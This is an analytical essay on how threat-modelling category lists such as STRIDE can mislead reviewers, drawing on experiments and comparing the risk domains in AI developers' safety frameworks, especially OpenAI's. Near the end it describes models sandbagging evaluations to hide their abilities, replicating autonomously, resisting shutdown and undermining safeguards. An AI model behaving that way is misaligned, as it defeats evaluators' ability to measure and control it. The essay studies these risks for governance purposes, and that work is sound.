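Dhillon (2011), in *Developer-Driven Threat Modeling*, described the storage company EMC's move to its own method. According to Scandariato and colleagues, he objected to STRIDE mainly because going through a diagram element by element takes too long. EMC's developers instead labelled the diagram with details such as the programming language and the type of data flow, then compared it with a library of 35 patterns. If a process offered a web interface, for example, they had to consider cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another visitor's browser. Citing 30 industrial projects,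 Dhillon reported that the method found threats as effectively as STRIDE in less time, but his comparison was anecdotal.

Dhillon's method directs attention according to the technology in use, which seems better than going by the number of arrows in the diagram. But his pattern library is still a list, and a longer one, which can contain only weaknesses that somebody has already recognised. His criticism therefore supports using a better-targeted list, but gives little support to the broader claim that completed lists mislead people.

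### The form as a compliance target

Managers need a way to tell whether a review was good enough, but the field has none. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues call for validated measures of the quality of a threat model, and report that some businesses think dealing with a "top 10" of threats can replace a systematic review. One Dutch interviewee called the belief that threat modelling works "an article of faith". A count of completed cells is therefore tempting, because it takes little effort and anyone can check it.

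Most of the Dutch organisations avoided making threat modelling compulsory because they expected it to become a box-ticking exercise. Where a policy did require it, one interviewee said of the teams, "they just want a list, and ticked off". Another predicted that under compliance requirements people would stop writing things down, which would be worse than box-ticking because the document would omit threats the team knew about. The interviewees blamed a shortage of time, not a lack of interest in security, and said that managers rarely attended the sessions and mostly heard the results afterwards. The people with the most reason to take comfort from a completed list therefore often don't see how the team completed it.

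Thirteen interviewees are too few to show how common this is. Few of their organisations made reviews compulsory, so many of the remarks about compulsory reviews were predictions. But the interviewees were mostly advocates of threat modelling, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The same worry appears in the Manifesto, which puts finding and fixing design problems "over checkbox compliance".

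Auditors like headings because they are easy to check, but a team that knows what the auditor will check has a reason to work on that and neglect the rest. This counts against the argument that lists make good commitments.

### Below threshold in every listed domain

These critics were writing about software and the organisations that run it, but their argument extends to AI. Suppose a developer reports that its new model is below the threshold for biological weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, and a minister concludes that the model is safe. All three results may be accurate, but the minister is also assuming that the tests would have revealed any dangerous ability in those domains and that the model can't do severe harm in any other way. Better tests in the three domains could support the first assumption but not the second.

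Unlike STRIDE, risk domains can include harm done by a customer who breaks no access rules, but only if that harm is on the list. A gang with a paid account in good standing might use the model to write friendly letters to thousands of lonely pensioners and eventually ask each for money. Fraud isn't one of the three domains, and any single letter would look innocent, as would any one of the reseller's accounts.

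The software studies can't show how often people misread safety reports in this way, but an experiment could. Researchers would give officials the same test results, tell half of them which severe harms the developer had not tested for, and ask everyone how likely the model was to cause severe harm. If the officials who saw only the results were much less worried, the results had probably reassured them too much, although some of the difference might come from the other group having read about frightening harms. If both groups gave similar answers, the officials were already allowing for what the results left out.

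### A bad list or bad use

The obvious reply is that the people who use the lists are at fault, and several of the critics' own texts support it. Gumbley tells developers to start from the threats to their particular system "rather than just following a checklist", but then recommends STRIDE to beginners for brainstorming. In the guide's worked example, a team applies STRIDE to a grocery site's customer-details page and discovers that the system behind the page would answer requests from people who hadn't logged in. The Manifesto, which Shostack co-wrote, recommends a systematic approach. Microsoft's own guidance describes STRIDE as a way to list threats "that fall into these categories", a much more modest claim than finding every threat.

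Gumbley also wants product owners, who decide what the software should do, to attend the sessions because they understand the business. In the ticket shop, the product owner would very likely know about resellers and might mention them whichever STRIDE letter the group was discussing.

To tell whether a list is flawed or badly used, researchers could give the ticket shop's design to three groups. The first would fill in the chart against a deadline, for a manager who counts completed cells. The second would have the same chart, plenty of time, a product owner in the room and Tarandach's instruction to keep going. The third would work under the same conditions as the second, but with an extra heading on the chart for harm through normal use. If the second group found the resellers and the first didn't, the problem would be how people use the list. If only the third group found them, the list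 would be missing a category.

Even if research showed that reviewers miss threats because they use the list badly, the list would still be part of the problem. Microsoft designed STRIDE-per-element for engineers with perhaps two hours of training and a product to ship, so hurried use is normal. If most such teams stop when the cells are full, telling them to think harder is unlikely to change much. Changing the form might work better, for instance by adding a row for threats that no cell suggested, which the software would never mark as complete.

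## What experiments show about threats found and missed

An extra row for unprompted threats would help most if teams already dealt with the threats the cells suggest, but a study at KU Leuven indicates that beginners often don't. Scandariato and colleagues, whose diagrams gave the earlier estimate of four or five threats per cell, had 57 students use STRIDE over three years and counted the threats they found, missed and got wrong.

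### The KU Leuven study

The students were in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. The core of the study covers its first two years, when 41 students worked in ten teams. They analysed a system that a newspaper publisher uses to produce a digital edition, sell advertisements in it and deliver it to subscribers. Seven teams chose to analyse one part of the system, and three analysed all of it.

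The participants had more training than most engineers at Microsoft. After three lectures, they had a four-hour supervised session and about ten days to finish at home. Besides the chart, they had twelve "threat trees" from a Microsoft handbook, which divide a heading such as tampering with a data flow into specific attacks, called leaves. Denial of service had as many as 20 leaves and information disclosure 16.

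Two of the researchers marked the reports. They first decided which leaves applied to the publishing system, then accepted a reported threat if it matched one of those leaves and the team had described it realistically. They worked separately and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. Teams did not have to repeat a threat for every data flow it affected, so most teams had about 60 distinct threats to find.

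Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. On average, about four in five of the threats a team reported were real, but the team missed nearly two-thirds of those it could have reported. The researchers had considered 0.8 a good score on both measures.

One team found 18 threats and missed 44, so its recall was 18 ÷ 62, or 0.29. Another found 53 and missed 2, for a recall of 53 ÷ 55, or 0.96. No other team scored above 0.63, and the other nine averaged 0.29, so this one result raises the overall average considerably.

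The best team had analysed the part of the system that subscribers and advertisers use. Two other teams analysed the same part and found 15 and 38 valid threats. All three had the same training and the same catalogue, so the catalogue can't account for the difference. Time doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers found no link between the hours a team put in and the number of valid threats it found, though with ten teams they could have detected only a strong one. On average, a team found 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour if the time spent writing them up is included.

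In the third year, four new teams added login and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams were more than three times as large and they spent about three times as long, but their scores were similar, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31. Only one researcher marked these reports.

The low recall is more surprising because every threat the students missed was a leaf in the catalogue they were supposed to use. The researchers looked for particular threats that teams kept forgetting and found none. They had the impression that the number of leaves overwhelmed the teams, especially under denial of service, where the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. This gives some support to Shostack's preference for short lists, although nobody in the study used a shorter one. It also suggests that the usual remedy for missed threats, adding more detailed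 prompts under each heading, can fail because people don't get through them.

### Measuring recall against the list

The study is seriously limited as evidence about category lists because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was listed in STRIDE's own catalogue, so a missing category could never count as a miss. A team with a recall of 1 would have covered the whole catalogue, which is a more demanding version of cell coverage but still not threat coverage.

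A valid threat had to match a leaf, so if a team looked further and found a real threat with no matching leaf, it would count as an error and lower the team's precision. For example, a team might have noticed that an advertiser with a proper account could pay for an ordinary advertisement that draws subscribers into a bad investment, and been marked down because no leaf covered it. There is no sign that this happened often. The researchers looked most closely at errors under repudiation, and found mostly vague threats or ones that the stated assumptions ruled out.

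Suppose a team finds F of the L real threats in the catalogue and G of the U real threats outside it. The study measures F ÷ L, but someone relying on the review needs to know (F + G) ÷ (L + U). If there were 20 real threats outside the catalogue and the best team found none of them, its recall would fall from 0.96 (53 ÷ 55) to 0.71 (53 ÷ 75). The number 20 is hypothetical, and marking more reports against the same catalogue would not help estimate the true number.

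The study also had no group that worked without the list, so its recall of 0.36 doesn't show whether STRIDE helped. STRIDE more than tripled recall if similar students working unaided would have found a tenth of the threats, but lowered it if they would have found half. Critics who cite the figure as evidence against STRIDE and defenders who blame the students' inexperience are both assuming how many threats unaided students would have found.

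The third year came closest to a comparison, because the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before using it, every team neglected authentication, even though the researchers had explicitly asked for it. The students assumed that users would log in somehow, and no team defined what an authenticated customer was. Their access rules covered creating and updating articles but never deleting them, and there was no fallback if a rule failed.

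After using STRIDE, the teams required passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted channels for sending them and sessions that expire. They proposed watching for repeated login attempts. Earlier they had thought only about customers proving their identity to the system, but now they saw that the system should also prove its identity to customers, to protect them from scams. Some teams added encryption of stored data in case an insider got past the access rules.

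This is the best evidence in the study that STRIDE makes people think of things they would otherwise overlook, but it is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. When the students wrote the second set of requirements, they already knew the problem and had built the login controls into the design. They had also followed another published method for deriving requirements in their first attempt, so the study didn't compare STRIDE with unaided work. A control group that spent the same hours trying again without STRIDE would show how much of the improvement came from using it.

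### One method against another

Other researchers have compared methods, but each method gave reviewers some structure. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), Tuma and Scandariato randomly assigned 110 master's students, in 27 teams, to analyse the same home-monitoring system with one of two versions of STRIDE. Fourteen teams used STRIDE-per-element. The other thirteen used STRIDE-per-interaction, which examines pairs of components that exchange data, such as a smoke sensor and the device that links a house to the internet.

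Both groups had a precision of 0.60, but recall was 0.62 for STRIDE-per-element and 0.49 for STRIDE-per-interaction, a statistically significant difference. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the standard complaint that STRIDE examines components one at a time. The per-interaction teams also drew somewhat larger diagrams, which may have given them more to miss, and had more complicated instructions. The per-element teams found about one more valid threat per hour, though that could have been chance. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), which repeated the comparison with 45 students, adds that the earlier experiments had not tested whether the two versions were equivalent. The lack of an observed difference in precision therefore does not show that the versions are equally precise.

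One of the experimenters had drawn up a separate set of correct threats for each team's diagram, so the two studies measured recall against different things. The 0.62 therefore doesn't show that these students were much more thorough than the ones in Leuven.

Tuma and Scandariato also found direct evidence for the critics' worry about filling cells. About 30% of all the threats that teams reported were duplicates. The two main causes were clumsy grouping of similar components and what the experimenters called fabrication, in which teams came up with threats to complete the table of elements and categories. The experiment doesn't show how many duplicates came from each cause, but some students padded the table even though they faced no audit.

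The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared STRIDE with two methods that don't start from a data-flow diagram, Security Cards and Persona non Grata. Security Cards is a deck of 42 cards for brainstorming about who might be harmed, why somebody would attack, what resources they would have and how they would do it. Each of these four groups includes a card for unusual answers, which is much like the extra row. Persona non Grata has reviewers invent an attacker and work out what that person would do. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives the example of "Mike", a rejected job applicant who takes revenge on a town by making its pumping stations release sewage. Mike is based on a man who did this in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

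More than 250 people took part, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to a drone or to an aircraft-maintenance app, then learned another and applied it to the other system. The results cover 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using Persona non Grata. As a group, the Security Cards teams found the most types of threat, but results varied a lot from team to team, as they did with STRIDE. Teams using Persona non Grata had the most consistent results but found a narrower range of threats. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

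The institute's researchers judged teams mainly by how many of the threat types identified by professionals they also found. Some methods produced many threats outside the professionals' set, and Mead wrote that these "may be false positives or just unusual". The difference matters for the dispute about lists. If they are false positives, the brainstorming wasted time, but if they are unusual and real, it found threats that the professionals had missed. *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a later survey from the same institute, describes Security Cards as finding almost all threat types while producing many false positives. It does not mention the uncertainty about which threats were false positives and which were just unusual.

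Counting threats also treats a trivial one as equal to a disastrous one. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, considered priority as well as number when comparing STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that pays more attention to risk. In two industrial case studies, carried out partly with the vehicle maker Volvo Group, participants found threats at the same rate with both methods but found twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that two methods can match on a simple count and differ on the threats a company would most want to know about.

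The same case studies found that security expertise affected the quality of the results only slightly, which is some evidence against the view that experts do far better than everyone else. Yskout and colleagues report that experienced practitioners rarely consult threat trees or top-ten lists systematically while looking for threats, and regard them as most useful for beginners. These are experts' descriptions of their own habits, so they don't show whether consulting a list would help experts find more threats.

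### Language models as reviewers

A language model could work through every leaf of a threat tree in minutes, so the catalogue's size should be less of a problem for it than for the Leuven students. Judging whether it has found every threat is as hard as before, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have had to choose a reference set, as earlier ones did.

*AegisShield* (2025) compares AI-generated threat models with published case studies, mainly ones that used STRIDE or DREAD, a Microsoft scheme for scoring threats. One case study, on drones for hire, lists 13 threats. A program that reproduced all 13 would match what earlier reviewers found using much the same categories. If it produced a fourteenth, someone would have to decide whether it was an error or a real threat the reviewers had missed, as with the Security Cards teams.

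*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well language models assign threats to 5G mobile networks to the six STRIDE categories. The models included small ones and ones adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". The study tested sorting threats rather than finding them, and people who are good at finding threats can still sort them differently, as the Microsoft specialists did when they disagreed about where to put replay. Models newer than those tested may well do better.

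Other researchers have looked for methods that rely less on STRIDE. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that builds attack trees, which start with an attacker's goal and branch into ways of achieving it. Starting from goals could help the agents find harms that examining the system's components would not reveal. But the system then matches its results to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which may have no good match for a new kind of attack.

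*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have usually compared threat models with a "golden standard" written by an expert, and proposes using applications with known vulnerabilities instead. One of the methods it considers adds a language model to the usual process of drawing a diagram and applying STRIDE. A vulnerability that exists in a program is better evidence than an expert's opinion that a threat is plausible. But known vulnerabilities are ones that someone has already recognised, so this kind of test is much better at revealing threats that a method missed than categories that its list lacks.

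### Whether people notice what a list leaves out

A threat list can falsely reassure reviewers or managers only if they don't know roughly how much it missed. Scandariato and colleagues reported that their students rated the method as easy or moderately difficult and, in discussions at their final exams, seemed unaware of how many threats they had overlooked. The researchers recommended warning trainees about this to prevent overconfidence. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more valid threats, perhaps because they better understood what it involved. But the researchers never asked students directly how complete they thought their work was.

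Tuma and Scandariato did ask their students how well they thought they had done. Most believed that between half and three-quarters of the threats they had reported were correct, which was about right. They were slightly less confident that they had found every threat. The teams found about half of the threats overall (a recall of about 0.5), and 47.7% of the students estimated roughly that level. So some beginners can judge their own work fairly well, at least when a researcher asks them to, but about half could not.

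Experiments on car trouble test more directly what happens when a list omits a heading. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. Their example was a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

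Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions told them that the remaining categories probably did not cover every possibility, which was why "all other problems" was there. If these students had allowed fully for what was missing, they would have given "all other problems" everything that the first group gave to the missing branches, on top of its original share. The same three psychologists set out the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980):

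| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if they had allowed fully for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students should have made the share for "other" six times as large, but they less than doubled it. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

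The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and the psychologists described them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Their estimates were a little better than that description suggests. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 38.1% of failures to the branches that were missing from the shortened one. Among mechanics who saw the shortened tree, "other" rose by 15.5 percentage points, or about 40% of that share. For students who saw the same shortened tree, the equivalent was about 16%. Expertise may have helped, although only 29 mechanics took part and even they failed to account for most of the missing share.

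Later psychologists questioned the "out of sight, out of mind" explanation. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may have redefined the remaining branches. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably put a failed starter under "battery", since both involve electricity and a car that does nothing when the driver turns the key. That person remembered the fault but filed it under a different heading, much as a defender of STRIDE might file the ticket resellers under denial of service.

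In 1994, Tversky and Koehler proposed a broader explanation, called support theory, in which people judge an event more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen. "All other problems" names no specific problems, so people give it a low estimate even if they could name several when asked. This fits another result in the original paper, where splitting one branch into two made it seem more important.

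Redefinition alone can't easily explain the result of a second study, in which people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start for any reason. If they had only moved faults from one branch to another, their estimate of the overall chance of failure should have stayed the same. Forgetting faults would lower that estimate, and so would the lack of detail that Tversky and Koehler emphasised. Redefinition may still explain part of the shift towards the battery.

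The cause affects whether the extra row proposed for the STRIDE chart would help. Reviewers who stretch the existing headings may find a threat without another row. But if they forget what the headings don't mention, or give a vague heading too little weight, a row labelled "anything else" may stay nearly empty. The people in these experiments put too little in such a branch even though the instructions explained why it was there. A row with a specific question, such as who could do harm without breaking any rule, might work better.

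People in the car experiments judged a finished list and were not asked to search for faults, so they were more like a minister reading a safety report than an engineer writing one. They also estimated how often familiar breakdowns happen, with no attacker looking for gaps in the list. Applying the result to severe harm from an AI model is therefore an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one until somebody tests officials directly, because an official usually knows less about AI models than a mechanic knows about cars.

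### Which claims the evidence supports

Beginners can learn STRIDE quickly and use it to find real threats, as its defenders say. About 80% of the threats they reported in Leuven were real, compared with 60% in the later experiment. There is much less support for the claim that the chart lets a non-specialist be reasonably confident of having found the important threats. Students who had more training than Microsoft usually gave missed most of the threats in their own catalogue, though the researchers did not check whether the missed threats were the important ones.

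The critics' best-supported point is that people can follow the method and still overlook many threats. There is also some evidence that teams invent entries to fill a table, and good evidence from the car experiments that readers underestimate what a list omits. But most of the critics' evidence about reviewers concerns missed threats, and it supports changing how people work through the headings at least as much as adding new headings. It hardly covers misjudged threats, because the experimenters recorded whether a team had written a threat down but not whether anyone would have acted on it.

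None of these experiments compared reviewers who had a category list with similar reviewers who had none. They therefore can't test the defenders' central claim, that STRIDE helps people find more threats than they would unaided, or the critics' most serious charge, that a list draws attention away from threats outside it.

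## How AI developers choose their risk domains

The experiments on STRIDE took its six categories as given and measured how well people worked through them. AI developers write their own categories and sometimes change them, so it also matters how they decide which kinds of harm to include. A developer that leaves a kind of harm off its list may never test for it, however thoroughly it tests for the others.

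### The lists compared

OpenAI has two lists, in separate documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own policy on severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. When it announced the second document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised its framework in September 2025 and added a new kind of capability level in some domains in April 2026, according to its updated announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers, and the table below uses its description of Google DeepMind's domains. Meta's entry describes the 2025 framework that the paper assessed. The last two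 rows cover California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| List | Date | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
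| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research and development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025, updated April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack |
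| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | September 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; evading its developer's or user's control |
| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

Every list includes chemical and biological weapons, and nearly every list includes cyberattack. The lists differ more on manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations or interfere in elections. The EU's list includes it, California's doesn't, and OpenAI includes it in one of its documents but not the other.

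The developers did not choose their risk domains independently, so the agreement between their lists is weaker evidence that the lists are complete. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing domains, and OpenAI also takes advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If one company's list omits a risk, companies that borrow from it can easily omit the same risk.

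### OpenAI's first list

OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to follow its choice of risk categories from one version of its framework to the next. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four categories, each with four levels from low to critical: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below in every category with safeguards in place.

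OpenAI gave largely practical reasons for these headings. Testers could adapt a model to one domain to find out the worst it could do there, specialists could design the tests, and OpenAI could add safeguards in one domain without restricting the model everywhere. It also wanted "a relatively compact set". Shostack similarly defends short lists for engineers with little time. But headings that help organise a testing programme may not match the ways a model could do harm.

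OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its list of four risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It also said the categories came from an attempt to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. OpenAI seems to have assumed that every such catastrophe requires a model to be very good at one of a few things. If so, measuring those abilities would give warning of a catastrophe even if nobody had worked out its details.

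Defining categories by ability is a sensible way to use a short list, because such a category can cover uses its writers never imagined. OpenAI's persuasion category, for example, measured how convincing a model was, whatever people used it for. It would cover a gang that writes friendly letters to thousands of pensioners and later asks them for money, even if nobody at OpenAI had thought of that scheme. OpenAI also mentioned typical scams when explaining the category's medium level.

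A list of risk domains based on dangerous capabilities can't catch harm that requires none of them. Suppose 3,000 hospitals use the same model to check drug doses. After an update, the model approves a dangerous dose of one drug, and each hospital loses a patient before anybody connects the deaths. The same mistake, repeated at every hospital, has killed 3,000 people, and it required no skill at hacking, weapons design or persuasion, and no autonomous action.

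To deal with omissions, OpenAI committed to searching continually for "unknown unknowns", its term for kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. Its Preparedness team would watch for new risks, make the case for adding categories and report monthly to the company's leaders and board.

The sample scorecard in the same document shows how hard it is to report the results of such a search. It has a row for each of the four categories and a fifth for unknown unknowns, which it rates "low" risk both before and after safeguards. OpenAI stressed that the scores were only illustrative. It gave examples of tests that could support a score for the four named categories but none for unknown unknowns, and it is hard to see what those tests would be. A team can't rate the danger of risks it hasn't identified, though it can report that it searched and found none.

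### The five criteria in version 2

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2, which has three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests each new model that might reach a threshold in one of these categories. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

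To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets OpenAI's five criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
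4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with that little expertise, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent or repair it after a certain point.

Helping a novice make a known biological weapon meets all five criteria. The path from laboratory advice to an outbreak is easy to describe, and testers can ask a model to troubleshoot the laboratory steps. An outbreak could kill thousands, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. The novice could not have made the weapon with a search engine in 2021.

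Fraud is much further from meeting the criteria. If the gang took $5,000 from each victim, it would need 40 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. Thousands of gangs might together reach that total over several years, but banks and police would have time to respond, so the harm would fail the fifth criterion. Together, the third and fifth criteria exclude most harm that builds up from many small losses. There is a reasonable case for this, since society can learn from a harm's early victims only when the harm is slow. But excluding such harm is a choice about priorities, and a reader who sees only the three headings won't know that OpenAI made it.

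The first criterion excludes every risk that nobody has thought of, because no one can trace its causal path. That is unavoidable in a list of things to test, but it means the criteria can only sort risks that somebody has already found by other means.

The table follows the subjects of the 2023 list through OpenAI's later documents.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
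|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Under the CBRN heading, but absent from the higher tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | A heading with no tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, as part of autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control, with tiers |
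| Other kinds of autonomy | Tracked | Research | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |

### Risks that nobody can yet measure

The requirement that a risk be measurable is the most contentious of the five. A capability could meet the other four and still not become a Tracked Category because nobody knows how to test for it, which is no evidence that the risk is small.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons partly reflects how hard the risk is to test. OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also argued that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which no chatbot can supply. That second argument is about the likelihood of harm, and it would justify a lower priority even if testing were easy.

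Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, to the point of causing severe harm. In 2023 OpenAI counted a model that could profitably survive and replicate by itself as a critical risk. By 2025 it had decided that the threat models for autonomous replication and long-range autonomy were not mature enough for Tracked Categories, and it moved both to research without concluding that the dangers were smaller.

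In OpenAI's defence, the best argument for lists of AI risks is that they let outsiders check whether a developer keeps its promises. Outsiders couldn't check a promise to halt development when a model reaches a dangerous level of an ability that nobody can test.

A more cautious developer could treat a model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has already treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Applying this rule to every risk that nobody can measure would stop all releases, but OpenAI could apply it to one or two of the most severe risks. It could also set provisional thresholds, as it did in 2023, when it described its levels as speculative and planned to refine them.

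Sandbagging, one of the Research Categories, also affects the reliability of all the tests. It is a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in an evaluation than under real conditions, for instance by doing badly on purpose. A model that sandbagged well enough could score below the threshold for cyberattack while its real ability was well above it. OpenAI says it will either use testing methods that overcome sandbagging or assume the highest level of ability the model might be hiding. Both responses depend on knowing roughly how much a model can hide, which researchers cannot yet measure.

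### What covers the rest

OpenAI answers the objection by saying that risks outside the Tracked Categories still get attention. Its Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and can recommend changes.

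These commitments are useful, but no Research Category has a threshold that stops a release by itself. The response listed for undermining safeguards applies only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. So a model that was good at sabotaging its safeguards but only moderately capable in biology, cyberattack and AI research would not trigger it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, makes the related objection that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). The framework is less clear than this suggests. Its table of required safeguards mentions misalignment only under cyberattack, but under long-range autonomy, OpenAI also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reaches High in any Tracked Category.

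Persuasion is outside both sets of categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now handles it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion does not fit its criteria because the framework focuses on a specific definition of severe harm.

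That explanation is short for such a large change of view. In 2023 OpenAI described critical persuasive ability as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds severe by any definition. OpenAI may since have concluded that models were unlikely to become that persuasive, or that it could learn little from tests before release. Either would be a respectable reason, but version 2 doesn't set out the argument, so outsiders can't assess it.

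OpenAI's other safety work may protect people from scams and propaganda better than a Tracked Category would, since it can respond to what users are doing. Ordinary accuracy testing might likewise catch the hospital model's mistake. But when a risk moves to this other work, outsiders have less to check. In 2023 they could have asked whether a model's persuasion score was high enough to block its release, but version 2 has no such score.

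### What became of the search for unknown risks

In an appendix to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists twelve key changes and explains, among other things, why it removed the low and medium levels, dropped persuasion and gave less priority to safety drills. The new version also lacks the earlier promise to search continually for unknown unknowns, but OpenAI doesn't mention that search in the appendix.

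Some related commitments remain. OpenAI decides which capabilities to track through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, using its own research and advice from outside experts, industry and government. It reviews the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. A new kind of risk could reach the list this way, but deciding how to respond to new information is a more modest task than actively looking for it.

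OpenAI may still search for unknown risks without promising to. The log covers only "key changes", so the omission could mean that OpenAI saw the new assessment process as a replacement for the old search. Even so, in the beta OpenAI assigned the search to a named team that reported monthly, and readers of version 2 cannot tell who is responsible for it now.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework drops the beta's warning about gaps in its list of risk categories, which makes the list easier to mistake for a complete one. It includes a caution against treating its examples of safeguards as comprehensive, but none about its categories. It opens with OpenAI's belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm.

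*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### The list for regulators

Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI brought manipulation back as one of the four headings in its Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote the framework to meet the baseline requirements of the EU Code and several laws, including California's. The law is the most likely reason manipulation returned, since the EU Code names harmful manipulation and OpenAI's own criteria had excluded it.

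The document also sets a much lower bar for severity. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as severe under one OpenAI document but not the other.

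The four domains differ a good deal in how much detail OpenAI gives. Cyberattack has three tiers of capability, each with examples. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three domains, but has not yet worked out how to do so for manipulation, where it thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. That could well be right, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, none of which exist in a laboratory test. But under this approach, no test result for manipulation can stop a release.

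Loss of control has three tiers, which OpenAI also describes as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. CBRN also has three tiers, but the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the company repeats its earlier reasons and promises more research. An official who saw "CBRN" on the list might reasonably but wrongly assume that OpenAI had a threshold for nuclear weapons.

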